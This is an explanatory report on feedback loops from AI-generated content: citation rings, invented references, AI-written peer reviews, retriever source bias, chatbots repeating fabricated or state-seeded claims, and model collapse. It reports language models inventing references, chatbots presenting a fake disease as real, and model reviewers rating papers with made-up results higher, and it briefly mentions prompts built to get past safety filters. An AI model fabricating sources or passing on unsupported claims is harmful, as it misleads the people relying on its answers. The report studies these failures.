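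Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, therefore compare the citations between journals with the number that their sizes and fields would predict. Their program, CIDRE, first sorts journals into fields by who cites whom. For any two journals X and Y, it then calculates

expected citations from X to Y = citations from X's field to Y's field × X's share of the citations its field gives × Y's share of the citations its field receives

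Suppose journals X and Y are in a field whose journals cite one another 60,000 times a year. If X gives 2% of the field's citations and Y receives 1%, X should cite Y about 60,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 12 times. If X cites Y 90 times instead, CIDRE treats the link as excessive, because a count that high would almost never occur by chance.

1. The program keeps only the excessive links in which more than half of the citations go to papers from the previous two years, since only those raise the impact factor.
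2. For each journal, it calculates what share of the citations it gives, and what share of those it receives, run along excessive links to or from other journals still under consideration.
3. It removes every journal for which both shares are below 15%, recalculates, and repeats until no more journals drop out.
4. It reports each remaining set of linked journals as a group if they exchanged enough citations, with a minimum of about 50.

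CIDRE found 184 such groups among 48,821 journals between 2010 and 2019. Kojaku and colleagues compared them with 22 groups that Journal Citation Reports, which publishes impact factors, had suspended from its rankings for excessive citation between journals. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, 10 of them before the suspension. Three standard programs for finding clusters in networks matched none of the 22. The comparison slightly favors CIDRE because the team chose the 15% threshold to fit the suspended journals, all of which had received at least that share of their citations from their partners.

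Honest specialists can look like a ring because the calculation assumes that authors spread their citations across a whole field. If only six botany journals publish work on ferns, fern researchers will cite those six far more often than the journals' size would predict. Shared tools and reference works have the same effect. In one group that CIDRE flagged, two crystallography journals had cited a single paper 594 times in a year. The paper describes software that many crystallographers use, and the journals required users to cite it. In another group, the *Keats-Shelley Journal* had published its annual bibliography, 40 pages of references that accounted for more than half of the impact factor of seven literary journals.

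Other cases are harder to judge. Two surgical journals required authors to cite a reporting guideline published in a third journal, and in 2019 they cited that journal 483 times. The guideline may well improve surgical reports, but its author was managing editor of both the journal that published it and one of the two that required it. Kojaku and colleagues therefore say CIDRE should support expert judgement rather than replace it.

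The method could also miss a well-established ring. It identifies fields from 20 years of citations, so it could classify journals that had cited one another heavily for most of that time as a separate field. Their expected citations would then be high, and their actual citations would not look excessive. CIDRE does not examine the text of papers, so it should work equally well whether people or programs wrote them. However, it tests journals and would need adapting to find rings of authors.

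### References to papers that do not exist

Citation counts can also rise without anybody trying to cheat. A language model asked for references may invent a paper with a plausible title and authors. If a researcher publishes the reference without checking it, Google Scholar may list the invented paper. Other researchers and models may then find the entry and cite it.

Zhao and colleagues made the largest measurement so far of how many such references reach print. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against databases of known titles. Some real references also fail to match, because of misspellings or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the increase over the rate of unmatched references before language models were widely used.

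| Collection | Probably invented references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, maths and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team's total for 2025, 146,932, assumes that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined a 10% sample of papers. The estimate covers only invented titles. It leaves out citations of real papers for claims those papers do not contain, which Zhao and colleagues think are more common and harder to detect.

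Other researchers have counted individual cases at conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings, where 2.3% of papers had at least one. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers came from the most recent conference.

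The rates differ partly because some studies count references and others count papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) put the share of fabricated references in surveys of AI research at around 0.1%. If every reference had that chance of being fabricated, about 4% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one fabricated reference. This is compatible with *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), which found untraceable references in up to 6% of the 2025 papers at some computing conferences. That paper also notes that nobody can prove a given reference came from a language model.

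Existing checks catch only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. When journals later published bioRxiv preprints that contained such references, 85.3% of the references remained in the published versions. Since then, arXiv has begun suspending authors for a year if they submit unchecked output from a language model. Invented references are among the evidence arXiv accepts, according to CERN Courier (2026).

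It is less clear how often invented references spread from paper to paper. *GhostCite* (2026) followed one incorrect reference that appeared in 16 papers at three leading AI conferences and had 220 citations on Google Scholar. The error probably came from a button that supplies ready-made references and returned the wrong title. In another case, a prominent paper printed a reference with errors and later papers copied it. Researchers clearly reuse references without checking them, but neither error is known to have started with a language model.

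*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* is a useful warning against assuming that phantom citations must accumulate. Its first version projected that they would, from one generation of survey papers to the next. A manual check of the references then found that the true rate was too low to support the projection. The current version withdraws it and leaves open whether the errors are copied from paper to paper.

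Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for nonexistent papers that other papers already cite. Some of these references were probably copied from one paper to another, although two researchers who use the same model could also receive the same invented reference independently. The audit probably missed the invented references that were repeated most, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited it.

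Invented references can also raise real researchers' citation counts. When an invented paper's listed author matched a real researcher, that researcher had on average 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references.

### AI-written reviews of AI-written papers

Some researchers who review papers for conferences and journals now leave the work to a language model. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, estimated that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were written entirely by AI, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites an earlier finding that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews. The difference between the two figures does not measure growth, because the earlier one includes reviews that people wrote with some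 help from AI.

Detectors are also less reliable when a person and an AI both contributed to a text. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained a classifier to separate human-written reviews from AI-generated ones, and notes that the classifier mostly identifies AI text that people barely edited. As with product reviews, a text polished by AI may still express a person's own judgement.

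Reviews from the same model are less independent. If 21% of reviews are machine-written and spread at random, and each paper gets four reviews, about one paper in five will have at least two machine-written ones. An editor who sees two favourable reports may be reading much the same opinion twice. Similarly, the nine model judges at the start of this report were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

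*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when models write papers as well as review them. For each of 100 real ICLR submissions, DeepSeek models wrote a paper on the same topic. The models predicted their results instead of running experiments, and the team capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. In an updated version of the study, three models from 2026 reviewed all the papers on a ten-point scale.

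| Reviewing model | Human papers | AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

All three models gave higher scores to the AI-written papers, even though the results in them were made up. The score gaps were small, but many papers scored close to the acceptance threshold of 6, so acceptance rates differed much more. DeepSeek's reviewer did not favour DeepSeek's papers more than GPT-5.5 did, which suggests that the reviewers favour something model-written papers have in common, not papers from their own model family.

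The higher scores would be fair if the AI papers were better, so people with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. These 15 pairs were also chosen because the AI paper had the largest lead in them, which is where the models were most likely to have overrated it. The comparison therefore shows that model reviewers can be wrong about such papers, but not that they usually are.

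In a separate test, a model reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, and their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Clearer writing may deserve part of that increase, but authors who know about the effect have a reason to run every paper through a model. If they do, the score becomes a less reliable measure of the research.

### The arXiv cap and the growth in papers

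On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up far more than their share of the moderators' time.

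Submissions rose another 4% in October to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This does not prove that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. A cap on each submitter also cannot stop growth from new submitters. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that it counts only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can avoid the cap by taking turns submitting, and a business that sells fake papers can do the same.

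The cap slows the first kind of loop on arXiv. Somebody with 20 generated papers now needs ten accounts or ten months to post them, and since January 2026 a new account has also needed an endorsement from an established author. But arXiv was already the only server that had kept out the fictitious researcher of fake news.

The number of papers can rise without research getting worse. Avasthi argues that scientists who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days, and that the cap punishes them along with the spammers. Mathematics has the clearest examples of useful output. Language models can write proofs in a formal language, and a small, separate program checks every step. A proof that passes is correct regardless of who wrote it, how many people cite it or what a reviewer thought of the style. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and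 decide whether the result matters.

Most other papers have no such check, and the number of submissions is not a measure of how many are good. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited non-existent papers had published much less than their peers before 2023 but had caught up by 2025. Some of the growth therefore comes from people who do not check their references, although a careless reference does not make the rest of a paper worthless.

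Growth in the number of papers would make citation counts somewhat less informative even if every new paper were excellent. The arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' audit have about 30 references each. At that rate, the submissions of September 2026 contain about 1.2 million references, compared with 600,000 two years earlier. The average paper's citation count can rise simply because more papers are being published, so a hiring committee should compare a candidate's count only with those of papers from the same field and year.

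## Search engines and chatbots that read machine-written pages

Chatbots that search the web can spread a false claim much as researchers spread an invented reference by copying it from one another without looking for the original. Before answering, these chatbots look up web pages and give passages from them to the language model, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot which forecast service is best for farms, and the answer recommends Brolly.

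1. That person publishes the answer as an article, and a search engine adds it to its index.
2. Another person asks a chatbot a similar question. A program called a *retriever* scores the indexed pages by how well they match the question and passes the best ten or so to the language model.
3. The model writes an answer that recommends Brolly and cites the article.
4. The second person publishes that answer too, so the next chatbot finds two pages that agree.

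The loop can run as fast as search engines index new pages because it works without retraining the language model.

Chatbots already cite a lot of machine-written pages. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used an AI-text detector to check the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. The detector classed 38.9% of them as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith work for the search-marketing company Graphite, and most of their questions were about comparing products, businesses and the like. Marketers try hard to influence such comparisons. For the other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. These figures do not measure the loop itself, because nobody knows how many of the pages began as a chatbot's answer.

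### Source bias in retrievers

Older retrievers mostly match words shared by a question and a page. Neural retrievers turn the question and each page into long lists of numbers and compare those, so they can find a page that uses different words. In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tend to rank text from a language model above human text with the same meaning, a tendency they called *source bias*.

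Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced this result but found that it can depend on how a retriever was trained. In one collection of scientific passages, each paired with a rewrite by the model Llama 2, the retriever ANCE ranked the machine version of a correct passage first for 24.7% of queries and the human version first for 15.3%. But developers had trained ANCE and the other three retrievers in that test on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Another retriever, Contriever, which is available with and without that training, put the human version first more often without it (27.7% to 22.7%) and the machine version first more often with it (31.0% to 24.0%).

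Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found the same pattern when they tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers whose training relied on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 collections, while the other eight were inconsistent. The effect was modest. Machine text took on average about 55% of the top five places in those five retrievers' results, with higher places counting for more, and human text took 45%.

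Huang and colleagues trace retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the training examples. Passages that people mark as relevant tend to be more predictable to a language model than other passages. Machine-written text is also more predictable, so a retriever can learn to reward predictability. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the correlation between predictability and the retrievers' scores was never stronger than 0.033. Xion and Nejdl also measured predictability with the retrievers themselves and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance. The evidence is clearer that training causes much of the bias, so developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by choosing irrelevant training passages that resembled the relevant ones in features such as predictability.

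### AI–AI bias in language models

After the retriever picks pages, the language model chooses which of them to use. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and each pair appeared in both orders. Research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written which text.

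| Items | Models choosing GPT-4's text | People choosing GPT-4's text | Models choosing GPT-3.5's text | People choosing GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap between models and people is very large for products but absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures are rough because only 13 assistants took part, six for each type of item. All five models are also several generations old.

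Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether models favour their own writing in particular. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how often they chose machine text in general and how often other models chose theirs. This difference could easily be chance, and the data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five points. The models therefore seem to share a preference for machine-written text, like the model reviewers that favoured AI-written papers. This reinforces the loop, because other companies' chatbots will also favour an article based on one company's chatbot. The order of the two texts also influenced the choices, deciding 40% of them in the median run where Żatuchin could check.

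### Simulated loops

Several teams have simulated what happens when generated pages are repeatedly added to a search index. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) started with human-written texts and 200 questions from each of four standard sets. In each of ten rounds, five language models answered the questions and their answers were added to the collection. By the end, less than 10% of the top 50 search results were human-written. The simulation's design helps explain this result, because the collection by then held about 50 generated texts on each question, enough to fill the whole list, and no new human-written ones.

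The share of correct answers barely changed, but wrong answers became harder to catch. In the early rounds, the top five results often included a page with the correct answer even when the model got the question wrong. By the tenth round, the top five almost never included such a page, so a person who checked the sources would have found only support for the mistake.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, ran a similar simulation with real web pages. They took ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 queries and added one generated article per query in each of 20 rounds. By the end, generated articles made up 67% of the pages but about 80% of the top ten results. The chatbot's accuracy stayed around 68 to 70%.

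Part of this advantage was justified, because 67% of the generated articles were correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. But a language model had written each article by combining some of the same ten pages, so a chatbot that read eight of them had no more evidence than the original pages contained. Machine-written text does not always rank highly. In a second test, Yu and colleagues added generated articles with deliberate errors, and these took only 19% of the top ten places with a keyword retriever and almost none when a language model did the ranking.

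Druck and Smith studied how varied a chatbot's answers remain when it reads pages based on its earlier answers. In one version of their simulation, a model answers the same question ten times from five to ten web pages. It then expands one of the answers into an article, which replaces one of the pages before the next round. If a company appears in only one of the ten answers, the article has a 90% chance of leaving it out.

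Druck and Smith call the answers to a comparison question *collapsed* when all ten name exactly the same items. About 3% of these questions had collapsed before any replacement, and 22.8% had after one. Across all versions and types of question, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In a more realistic version, where the articles competed with the original pages in a search, 74% of 742 comparison questions still collapsed.

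When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times for a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, it settled on different lists. The names that survived depended partly on which answers happened to become articles early, so a unanimous result did not show that the model had found the best answer.

The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Better writing explains only part of this. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the models still cited their own articles almost three times as often as the original pages.

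This seems to contradict Żatuchin's result, possibly because the two tests differ. Laurito and colleagues' models chose between two descriptions of the same product, whereas Druck and Smith's article gives an answer that the model had already reached from much the same pages. The model may cite the article because it matches its own answer. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this match from the effect of style, and they did not test articles by a different model. The 79.6% is also not a forecast for the web, because their simulation adds no new human pages.

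### A made-up disease and a copied encyclopedia

The Swedish researcher Thunström tested chatbots by inventing an eye disease called bixonimania and describing it in fake papers. Clues in the papers included thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy and a statement that the entire paper was made up, according to Mind Matters. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* (Walker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot still presented the disease as real and advised people to see specialists. Homiletix reports that the search chatbot Perplexity said about one person in 90,000 had it, and that peer-reviewed work cited the fake papers. Those citations make the error circular, because a later search would find what looks like confirmation.

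Because bixonimania is an invented word, a search for it could find only the fake papers and pages that repeated them. The test therefore shows what chatbots do when nothing contradicts a claim, but not how they handle a false claim about a well-known disease. A chatbot could also have learned the word in training, and its answer alone does not show whether it did.

Chatbots have also used machine-written pages outside of experiments. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI, in October 2025, and Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that the encyclopedia's content soon appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Claude. According to Dataconomy, ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times when the Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions. It cited Grokipedia on obscure topics, including for a claim about the historian Richard Evans that the Guardian had already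 debunked.

Larger counts suggest that AI answers rarely cite Grokipedia. The analytics company Ahrefs found it in about 8,600 of 9.5 million Gemini answers (0.09%) and 567 of 120 million Google AI Overviews, according to figures from The Verge in TechYes' *Ai chatbots citing grokipedia*. Another firm estimates that it receives 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, Storyboard18 reports. But an average over millions of everyday questions is a poor guide to obscure ones, where Grokipedia may be one of only a few sources.

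Some of Grokipedia nearly duplicates Wikipedia. PolitiFact found that one entry was a 96% match for Wikipedia's article "Monday". A chatbot that cites both appears to have two independent sources, but an error in the Wikipedia text would probably be in both.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024, a figure NewsGuard quotes in a report on the AI Incident Database. Yet one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots instead of people, a tactic now known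 as *LLM grooming*.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate a month later. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts each, eight times per prompt. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support the claim.

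Part of the gap probably comes from how NewsGuard ran its audit. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. But their own 416 answers come from only 52 combinations of chatbot and prompt, and three of the four chatbots seldom changed their verdict when asked again, so the repeats add little information.

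All 34 Pravda citations came in response to narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable outlets have published so little that a search finds mostly poor sources. They conclude that little evidence exists of successful grooming.

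The two explanations overlap more than they appear to. A network that publishes millions of articles will be the main source on many small topics, even if it never displaces good coverage of large ones. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes data voids as a target for hostile states, and Lawfare explains how repeating a story across fringe sites can fill one. The low figures are good evidence that chatbots did not widely repeat Pravda's claims in 2025, but not that the articles had no effect.

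### Five pages and one audit

Suppose a chatbot looks up how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims and finds five pages that all describe the same NewsGuard audit. Three are the articles from Axios, The Decoder and Lawfare. The fourth is *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model, and the fifth is a later summary by Sadeghi, who co-wrote NewsGuard's report.

Assume that an audit is twice as likely to report a high rate if the true rate is high, and that the chatbot starts with even odds. If it treats the pages as five audits, it doubles the odds five times and reaches 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. But any error in NewsGuard's audit runs through all five pages. The correlation between their errors is 1, so the formula from the start of this report gives

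effective number = 5 / (1 + 4 × 1) = 1

and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. If the five writers had each done enough checking to lower the correlation to 0.8, their pages would be worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2 audits.

Alyukov and colleagues' study is a second audit. It reused five of NewsGuard's prompts, so it is not completely independent. If it were, and if it were equally strong evidence against the high rate, the odds would return to 1 to 1. A chatbot that counted pages would still put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of the high rate.

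Pages on the other side also repeat each other. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) gives the 5% and 8% figures from Alyukov and colleagues and adds only a quick test by its author, which found no Pravda links.

### Remedies

Search engines can remove near-duplicates by checking whether pages share runs of words. This would catch Grokipedia's copy of the Monday article, but not the five pages about NewsGuard, because each is worded differently. A language model can also reword a page for almost nothing. Even when the method finds two copies, the search engine still has to keep one, and a retriever with source bias may rank the machine-written copy higher.

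Filtering out AI-written pages would remove about 40% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in Druck and Smith's sample, many of which may be accurate. It would also miss an article that a person wrote based on a chatbot's answer.

Tracing a claim to its first source deals with the problem more directly and works well if pages name their sources. A program could link all five pages to NewsGuard because each mentions it. Claims about bixonimania can be traced to papers that are openly made up. But tracing often fails. People who publish a chatbot's answer may not say where it came from, and PolitiFact found a Grokipedia entry that cited the wrong chapter of a book. Unusual details can help in such cases. If two pages give a prevalence of one in 90,000 for a nonexistent disease, they almost certainly share a source.

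A chatbot that knows where its sources got their information can give less weight to those that share an origin, as in the calculation above. There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. Yu and colleagues proposed ranking pages partly by provenance but did not test the idea, and Druck and Smith left remedies to future work. In the experiments at the start of this report, a note about reprints helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but an instruction to count each source once could make Claude Opus 5.5 less accurate.

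Weighting also can't help when the only source is wrong. For such cases, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines display a warning when a topic has little reliable coverage and pass that warning on to chatbots. Someone who asked about bixonimania would then at least learn that the chatbot had found no reliable source for it.

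## Model collapse: training models on the output of models

The loop through web search requires no retraining. A slower loop forms when developers train a new model on *synthetic data*, meaning text, images or other data that earlier models produced. A model learns how common something is in human writing or in the world from how often it appears in the training data. If much of that data came from an earlier model, those frequencies reflect the earlier model's errors, and the new model adds its own. *Model collapse* is the loss of accuracy or diversity that can build up over generations of such training.

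### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace collapse to three kinds of error.

- *Statistical approximation error* comes from finite samples. Any limited set of examples leaves some things out by chance.
- *Functional expressivity error* comes from limited models. If people's heights cluster around two values, a model that can only draw a single bell curve will misdescribe them however much data it has. On its own, this error happens only once, because the next model can copy the single curve exactly.
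- *Functional approximation error* comes from imperfect training. A model may be able to represent the data well and still miss the best fit, because the training method favours some solutions over others.

Finite samples matter most, and they explain why rare cases vanish first. Suppose Brolly trains a model on 1,000 weather reports at a time, and hail appears in one report in 2,000. Even if the model copies every frequency perfectly, there is a 61% chance (0.9995 to the power of 1,000) that none of its next 1,000 reports mentions hail. Fog, which appears in one report in 100, has only a 0.004% chance of being left out. If hail is missing and the next model learns from those reports alone, neither it nor its successors can learn that hail exists.

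Over enough rounds, fog will probably vanish too. Its share rises and falls at random until every report describes the same kind of weather. The chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share, which is 1% for fog.

### Fitting a bell curve again and again

The simplest case that can be worked out exactly starts with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². We draw n samples from it, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process from the new curve, discarding the old samples each time.

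The standard *maximum-likelihood* fit sets the new variance to the average squared distance between the samples and their own mean, m. Squared distances from the true mean μ would average σ². Distances from m are smaller, because m always lies in the middle of the samples. The average squared distance falls by exactly (m − μ)², and the expected value of that is σ²/n. Therefore

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

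Every round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is

σ² × ((n − 1)/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples per round, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the variance is left after 100 rounds. Most runs keep less than that, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average.

| Rounds (n = 100) | Average variance left | Variance left in the median run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
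| 50 | 61% | 36% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 2% |

The curve also moves as it narrows. Each new mean differs slightly from the last, and nothing pulls it back towards μ. After 100 rounds, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and μ is 63% of σ², exactly the share of the variance that has been lost.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the fit, so the average variance over many runs stays at σ² in every round. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. After 100 rounds, the median run has lost nearly two-thirds of its variance, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse should be defined by what happens in a single run. A developer trains one sequence of language models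 and cannot afford to train hundreds.

Larger samples slow all of this down. With a million samples per round, the variance would take a million rounds to fall to 37%.

### The 2024 language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in *Nature* made the idea widely known, also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the collection, the model generated the next 64, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, and so on for nine generations, and ran the whole sequence five times.

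They scored each model by its *perplexity* on real articles, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Training only on generated text raised later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the team mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round, perplexity rose only slightly. That version also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the real articles may not account for all of the difference.

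Later models more often produced passages to which the first model assigned a high probability, as the theory of vanishing rare cases predicts. But they also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have generated.

Part of the first change probably came from the models' use of beam search to generate text. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it drops unusual wording even before sampling error does. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, point out that cautious settings like this remove rare cases from the next training set. The main objection to the experiment is that each generation learned only or almost only from the one before.

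### Replacement and accumulation

Training a new model doesn't remove older pages from the web, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training successive models. Under *replacement*, each model learns only from its predecessor's output, while under *accumulation*, each learns from the original data and all the synthetic data so far.

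They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number by giving each of d inputs a weight. The real data are T examples that follow some true weights, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples. It then generates T new outcomes with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe had already shown that the expected error of the k-th model under replacement is

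σ²d / (T − d − 1) × k

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

Under replacement, each round adds the full amount of new noise to the noise from earlier rounds. Under accumulation, the k-th batch is only 1/k of the data, so its noise moves the estimated weights 1/k as far and adds only 1/k² as much squared error.

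Accumulation also gives later models more data, which alone might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a third arrangement, in which each model trains on a purely synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The table shows errors relative to the first model's, which is set to 1.

| Model | Replacement | Larger synthetic set, nothing kept | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
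| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The extra data slow the growth of the error, but the error stops growing only if the old data are kept. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound beyond linear regression.

A bounded error can still be harmful. The thousandth model has a thousand times as much data as the first, yet its error is 64% larger. In this setting, a developer would do better to train only on the original data, without the models' output.

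The results for neural networks were similar but less consistent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the test measured drift from a fixed starting point, not from human writing. A model that generates the shapes of molecules also held steady under accumulation, but a model that generates faces still slowly got worse. Its faces kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses, so keeping the old data did not fully protect the rarer features.

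### A fixed training budget, and scarce real data

Accumulation assumes that each model can be trained on all the data so far. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens if the pool keeps growing but each model is trained on a random sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of model, from bell curves to language models, the error was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

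They also solved the bell-curve case for full accumulation. The average variance settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is again the number of samples per round. With 100 samples, this is 98.4% of the original variance, however many rounds follow. The average run loses less in an infinite number of rounds with the old data than it does in two rounds of maximum-likelihood fitting without them.

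In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested how synthetic data affect a model in a single round of training. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on between 128 and 12,000 real examples of answers to users' requests, mixed with varying numbers of synthetic ones. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data improved the model, and about 1,000 synthetic examples worked best. With more than 1,024 real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse. Some models trained only on real data did better than models trained on mixed sets with ten times as many real examples. The 1,024 threshold comes from one model and one dataset, so it may well differ for others.

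### Strong model collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. It found that even one synthetic example per 1,000 can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training and a fixed share of synthetic data. Let p be that share and c² the squared gap between the weights behind the synthetic data and the true ones. With N examples in total, and N much larger than d, the error is approximately

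σ²d/N + p²c²

The first term shrinks as the training set grows, but the second doesn't depend on N, so the error can't fall below p²c² unless the synthetic share shrinks or the synthetic data get better.

The figure of one in 1,000 is less alarming when put into the formula. If c² and σ² are both 1, a share of 0.1% sets the floor at one-millionth, and the first term falls that low only with a million examples per input. At a share of 10%, the floor is 0.01, and 100 examples per input are enough to reach it. Because the share is squared, cutting it tenfold lowers the floor a hundredfold.

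The formula may also explain why synthetic data helped Kazdan and colleagues' model only when real data were scarce. Suppose σ²d is 10 and c² is 0.02. With 100 real examples, the error is 0.1, and adding 100 synthetic ones lowers it to 0.055. With 10,000 real examples, the error is 0.001, and adding 10,000 synthetic ones raises it to 0.0055.

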